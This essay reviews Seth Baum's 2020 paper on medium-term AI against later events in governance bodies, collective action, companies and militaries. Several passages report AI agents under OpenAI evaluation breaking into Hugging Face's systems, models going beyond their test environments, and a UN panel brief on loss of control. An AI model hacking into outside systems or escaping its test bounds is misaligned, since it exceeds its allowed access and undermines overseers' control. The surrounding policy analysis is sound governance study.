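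Their proposed uses for AI include rules for military systems, policies against disinformation, protection from surveillance and manipulation, and norms for publishing research that others could misuse. One person might support these publishing norms because of crime and misinformation, and another because of the eventual open development of very advanced AI.

This is close to Baum's 2018 plan for shared actions, but Stix and Maas are more explicit about the drawbacks. People may settle on one policy too early, when further debate would have led them all to prefer another. They may also agree only on something vague, such as "responsible" development, which hides their differences without producing a policy. And the agreement may suddenly break down as AI changes, because nobody has worked out the reasons behind it.

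This approach seems more promising than a shared period of study for getting a particular policy passed, because it requires the least from either side. But it is brittle, so people who want an agreement to last still have reason to study the medium term. They need some idea of how AI and its effects will change while the agreement is in force. Stix and Maas also note an argument that AI well below human level could already pose catastrophic risks. If that is right, they write, handling the medium-term effects becomes particularly important.

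## What did Baum expect of governments, companies and militaries, and what has happened?

*Medium-Term Artificial Intelligence and Society* offers "a partial picture" of four areas that Baum knew something about: governance institutions, collective action, companies and militaries. It gives no dated timeline or story of how the next decades will go. Baum concludes that important things will happen in all four areas during the medium term, but admits that this is "not much of a conclusion", because AI was already important in 2020 and seemed likely to become more so.

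Baum found strong support for the medium-term hypothesis in governance institutions and ambiguous support in collective action. He left the question open for companies and saw "substantial potential" in militaries. He gave no probabilities or dates, so events since 2020 can rarely prove him right or wrong, but they do show which of his reasons have held up.

### Governance institutions

Baum argues that institutions last. The United Nations dates from 1945, and the same five countries still hold the permanent seats on its Security Council. Adding permanent members would take a consensus that nobody can reach. Argentina might object to Brazil, for example, and Pakistan to India. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which assesses climate research for governments, has existed since 1988. If AI institutions last as long, those that governments set up for near-term reasons may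 still exist when somebody builds AGI.

His main example was the Global Partnership on AI (GPAI), which Canada and France had proposed along the lines of the IPCC. Its early documents covered subjects like privacy, human rights and the future of work, with no particular focus on AGI. Baum thought this could change if people who cared about the long term took part.

GPAI was founded on June 15, 2020, about two weeks after Baum's paper came out, according to the OECD's *Global Partnership on Artificial Intelligence (GPAI)* (2026). In July 2024 it partnered with the OECD, an intergovernmental economic organization. The OECD's *About our work, partnerships and governance* now lists 46 member countries and the European Union, up from 15 founding members. Existing members admit new ones by consensus, the same requirement Baum blamed for the deadlock in the Security Council. Yet Argentina, Brazil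 and India belong to GPAI, probably because a seat there carries much less power than one on the Security Council.

Six years is a short time in which to judge GPAI's durability, and GPAI now depends on an older organization for staff support. Baum's comparisons may also overstate how often institutions last. The Security Council and the IPCC are well known partly because they lasted, and a fairer comparison would also include institutions that did not last.

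Even a durable institution can lose important members. In January 2026 the United States announced its withdrawal from the IPCC and 65 other international organizations, according to the Sabin Center for Climate Change Law's *White House and State Department Announce Withdrawals from International Organizations* (2026).

AGI hasn't obviously become part of GPAI's work. It isn't among the priorities that GPAI (2026) summarized from its February 2026 council meeting, which include agentic AI (systems that carry out tasks with some independence), AI in agriculture and better data on computing capacity.

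A newer body has come closer to what Baum hoped for. The UN General Assembly created the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI in August 2025, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Takes Action on Drafts on Security Council Equitable Representation*. The panel's 40 experts review existing research and report every year. The panel's *Preliminary Report*, from July 2026, covers presentist subjects such as education, child safety and human rights. It also discusses where AI is heading, and its central warning is that safeguards can't keep pace with AI's growing capabilities.

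That September the panel published a brief on a more futurist subject, the loss of human control. AI agents that OpenAI was evaluating had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026) found that three conditions for losing control had coincided in a real system: a misaligned goal, the capability to pursue it and an environment that allowed it. The panel didn't predict a severe loss of control, but it saw no assurance that people could control more capable agents.

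This confirms that one institution can work on both camps' concerns. It is weaker support for Baum's argument about durability. The panel began in 2025, and its first members' terms end in February 2029. If governments set up the most relevant institution as late as 2025, the design decisions of 2020 mattered less than Baum expected.

The panel also differs from the IPCC in ways that could affect how long it lasts. Tony Oweke, who represented a bloc of 134 developing countries in UN negotiations on AI, compares the two in the Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance*. Governments help choose the IPCC's questions, review its drafts and approve its summaries, and each assessment takes six or seven years. The AI panel works much faster and more independently. Its short briefs receive less scientific scrutiny than its annual reports, and the resolution that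 created it left its working methods vague. Oweke worries that scientists lose credibility if they are too close to governments and get ignored if they are too far away.

In February 2026, the United States voted against the General Assembly's appointment of members to the UN's AI panel. Only Paraguay joined it, while 117 countries voted in favor. The American representative called the panel and a related forum a "significant overreach of the UN's mandate and competence", according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel, Names Joint Inspection Unit Members* (2026). The American vote matters more than the count suggests because many of the leading AI companies are American.

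### Collective action

Even if every AI company would prefer that all of them test their models thoroughly, each may still gain by cutting its own tests short and releasing first. Baum notes that writers on long-term AI had discussed this collective action problem mostly as a race to reach AGI. Military competition was a near-term version, though not everyone agreed that there was an arms race.

De Neufville and Baum (2021) later reviewed this literature in *Collective Action on Artificial Intelligence*. They distinguish situations in which each participant's own interest conflicts with the collective interest from situations in which the two don't conflict. For instance, a company that would lose its customers after an accident has a selfish reason to test.

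Baum considers three kinds of solution, which he takes from the political scientist Elinor Ostrom's work on shared resources.

Government regulation is the most familiar approach. Some writers had proposed a global authority that could monitor AI projects everywhere and stop dangerous ones by force. Baum thought this was very unlikely for the foreseeable future because countries guard their sovereignty, and he noted that such an authority could become totalitarian. Even a modest treaty might not be achievable. People can develop AI anywhere, so nearly every country might have to join, and those countries differ greatly in their access to the technology.

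Private ownership is common for natural resources. Someone who owns a forest has a reason to preserve it and can charge other people to use it. Private ownership is harder to apply to software because it is difficult to restrict access. Access to advanced chips is easier to restrict because they are made in large factories that can't easily move or hide. Baum thought the manufacturers could conceivably demand cooperation from AI projects. But most of the benefits would go to other people, so the manufacturers had little incentive to try.

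The remaining option is community self-organizing, in which developers agree on rules among themselves. Baum's examples include the Partnership on AI, which brings companies together with groups such as Amnesty International. He observed that this approach often works in other fields, but the AI initiatives were too new to judge.

Baum's doubts about treaties look reasonable so far. The UN panel's reports are deliberately non-prescriptive. The United States objected even to those, so it seems unlikely to accept binding international limits soon.

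Individual governments have been more active. The Next Web contrasts the European Union's AI Act, which has mandatory requirements and penalties, with an American executive order of June 2026 that relied on goodwill. But the United States has also used export controls. Arnold & Porter's *America's AI Action Plan* (2025) reports that in July 2025 the Trump administration planned to expand its controls on AI computing power and press other countries to align theirs. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) describes how the Commerce Department applied export controls to AI models themselves in June 2026 and forced Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models until July 1.

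Chip controls rely on the difficulty of hiding hardware production, which Baum had noticed. He imagined manufacturers using this leverage, but in practice a government has. The purpose also differs, since the American plan aimed to deny China and other adversaries access to computing power and to protect American advantages. That may slow a competitor, but it is a way to win a race and gives the other side little reason to cooperate. The controls therefore confirm that hardware can be used as leverage, but they do not show that anyone can use it to solve a collective action problem.

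The American government has mostly preferred voluntary arrangements with its own companies. In August 2026 leading developers agreed to a framework that lets the government review their most advanced models. Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private*, reported that the public would not see the framework for the time being. Companies may have wondered how voluntary the framework was after what had happened to Anthropic's models in June.

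The White House Accord on Super Intelligence followed on September 29. ("Super intelligence" is the administration's new name for AI in general.) Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and Elon Musk's AI company signed it. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes four layers of safeguards. Companies should monitor their models' capabilities and alignment, including any tendency to hack into other systems. An internal team should check that this monitoring works, and an outside auditor should check it again. An independent board committee should oversee everyone involved and make sure the problems they find are fixed.

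The original text had no deadlines. In December the companies agreed to form their internal teams and hire auditors by the end of 2026, and to have minimum standards for their controls by January 31, 2027. They will also "aim" to hold the first board review by then. A company could meet the deadline for hiring auditors by signing a contract, since there is no date by which the auditors must finish their work, as Stan (2026) points out in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*.

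The accord combines Baum's categories. A government organized it, but it creates no legal requirements, and Trump said AI companies should police themselves. The signatories also agreed to meet regularly to develop standards, which is close to what Baum meant by community self-organizing. This could help with the testing problem above, because a company may be more willing to spend time on tests if it can see that its competitors are doing the same.

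However, all six signatories are American, so the accord does nothing to reassure them about developers in China. Companies were also very uneven in keeping the voluntary promises they made to the White House in 2023. Nvidia's signature brings in a major chip supplier, but none of the accord's four layers would require it to refuse chips to a customer with poor safety practices. Baum's word "ambiguous" still seems right, at least until the auditors report their findings.

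### Companies

Baum expected the profit motive to be a problem for AI in every period. He worried more specifically about what he calls AGI profit–R&D synergy, "any circumstance in which long-term AGI R&D delivers short-term profits".

Suppose AGI needs ten more years of research. Without synergy, funders have to pay for ten years of work with nothing to sell, and the project ends if they lose patience. With synergy, each intermediate system earns money that can pay for the next one. Slowing the research through regulation would then threaten a profitable business, and its owners would have reason to resist. Baum considers this inherently a medium-term issue, since it would arise while companies were developing AGI. He leaves open whether it would happen, because that depends on technical details.

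AI now involves a great deal of money. Anthropic went public on November 19, 2026, selling about $81 billion in shares, and was valued at roughly $1.75 trillion on its first day of trading, according to the Associated Press report *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever* (2026). Nvidia earned $65.3 billion on revenue of $115.8 billion in a single quarter, according to Xinhua's *Nvidia's Q3 revenue surges 103 pct as AI demand drives growth* (2026).

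Neither figure quite establishes synergy. Anthropic's share price reflects the profit investors expect, not current profit. Nvidia is already profitable, but its profit comes mainly from selling data center equipment, and AI developers are among those paying for it. Synergy also requires that the research that makes money lead to AGI. If today's methods can't do that, companies are selling valuable near-term AI, but there is no synergy.

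The record fits Baum's concept without confirming it, but that may not matter much for governance. A company that believes its products lead to AGI, and that can raise $81 billion from investors, already has an incentive to resist restrictions, as Baum worried, even if its belief turns out to be false.

*Corporate Governance of Artificial Intelligence in the Public Interest* (Cihon, Schuett and Baum, 2021) surveys who might push companies the other way: managers, workers and investors inside a company, and competitors, industry groups, nonprofits, the media and governments outside it. The accord's board committees and external auditors fit this scheme, as do public investors, although investors can push in either direction.

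Baum's other concern about companies is politicized skepticism, in which an industry spreads doubt about a risk to avoid regulation. Tobacco companies spread doubt about the link between smoking and cancer, and fossil fuel companies later did the same with global warming. One method is to fund research at think tanks that appear independent. Baum thought AI companies might do this too, and he pointed to a 2019 article from the Center for Data Innovation, a think tank, that warned of an "unchecked techno-panic" about AI. He could not establish how much of the center's funding came from industry and said he was not accusing it of a conflict of interest, so the article illustrates what politicized skepticism might look like but is not evidence that it was happening.

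The simplest version of the tobacco comparison fits the companies' recent behavior poorly, because they have volunteered a kind of evidence against their own products that tobacco companies did not. Mascellino notes that Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI had all disclosed incidents in which their models went beyond their test environments. By signing the accord, the companies also accepted that models might hack into systems and agreed that it may eventually make sense to turn the accord's measures into law.

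But a company can acknowledge a danger and still prefer to manage it without legal requirements. Companies may adopt voluntary measures because they sincerely want to act before lawmakers do, or because they want to make laws seem unnecessary. The accord is consistent with either motive.

Industry's influence on research is a subtler problem. Oweke writes that companies fund much of AI research, which skews it toward commercial uses and away from AI's effects on society. Four of the UN panel's 40 members work mainly for big American technology firms, and he notes that some of these firms have been accused of suppressing unfavorable research by their employees. Baum was concerned about similar conflicts of interest. These conflicts don't show that any of the four has played down a risk, and the panel's warnings in 2026 were not reassuring.

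### Militaries

Baum was more hopeful about the military than the many people in AI who distrusted it in 2020. Google employees, for example, had protested against Project Maven, their company's work for the Pentagon. He was hopeful because armed forces often plan decades ahead, as with the B-52H bomber, and have strong reasons to avoid weapons that behave unexpectedly. He cites a 2017 report for the Department of Defense that emphasized what it called the "ilities", including reliability, accountability and verifiability. The report treated weaknesses in these areas as a possible obstacle to military use of modern AI.

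Baum found little sign that militaries were trying to build AGI themselves. Most of the AGI projects with military connections were US academic groups that received research grants. One was a small team at Singapore's defense research agency, and none of the projects looked like a major strategic program.

Baum also thought that military caution would depend on peace. He cites Larry Schuette of the Office of Naval Research, who recalled that the United States opposed unrestricted submarine warfare until the attack on Pearl Harbor on December 7, 1941, then immediately changed its policy. When asked whether the country would keep opposing autonomous weapons, Schuette replied, "Is it December eighth or December sixth?"

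The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic fits poorly with this optimism. Anthropic wanted assurances that the military would not use its model Claude for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans, and the government refused any restrictions. Pete Hegseth, the head of the Pentagon, then labeled the company a "supply chain risk". Meanwhile, OpenAI, Google, SpaceX, Microsoft and others signed agreements with the Pentagon covering their own models, according to the Washington Examiner's *Big Tech companies agree to share AI models with US government*.

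Courts have disagreed about the label of "supply chain risk" given to Anthropic. In August 2026 a federal court in California ruled that one version of the label was unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's speech. On September 25 a federal appeals court voted two to one to uphold another version, which rests on a different law. The majority accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its models was a security risk, according to the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer in *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026). On October 13 Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, according to the news report *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case* (2026). The appeals ruling still stood in mid-November.

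This appears to reverse the roles that Baum hoped for, because a company asked for limits and the military rejected them. But the government's argument has something in common with the "ilities", since armed forces that rely on a model have reason to worry if its supplier can change how it behaves. They want a system that follows their instructions, while Anthropic's limits concerned what they might instruct it to do.

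Baum's case for military caution gives armed forces a reason to avoid accidents and malfunctions, but much less reason to accept outside limits on uses they intend. A military could advocate effectively for reliable AI and still oppose the restrictions on surveillance or weapons that many presentists want. For futurists, the benefit of military caution would depend on whether the danger comes from AI that disobeys its users or from users who give it harmful orders.

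This dispute supports Baum's expectation that militaries would stay involved in AI through the medium term, but one dispute in one country can't test his claim about peace and war. Militaries may influence AGI more as customers of the companies building it than through their own programs, and customers can insist on fewer restrictions as well as better testing. The UN's scientific panel is poorly placed to examine this influence because its mandate covers only non-military uses of AI.
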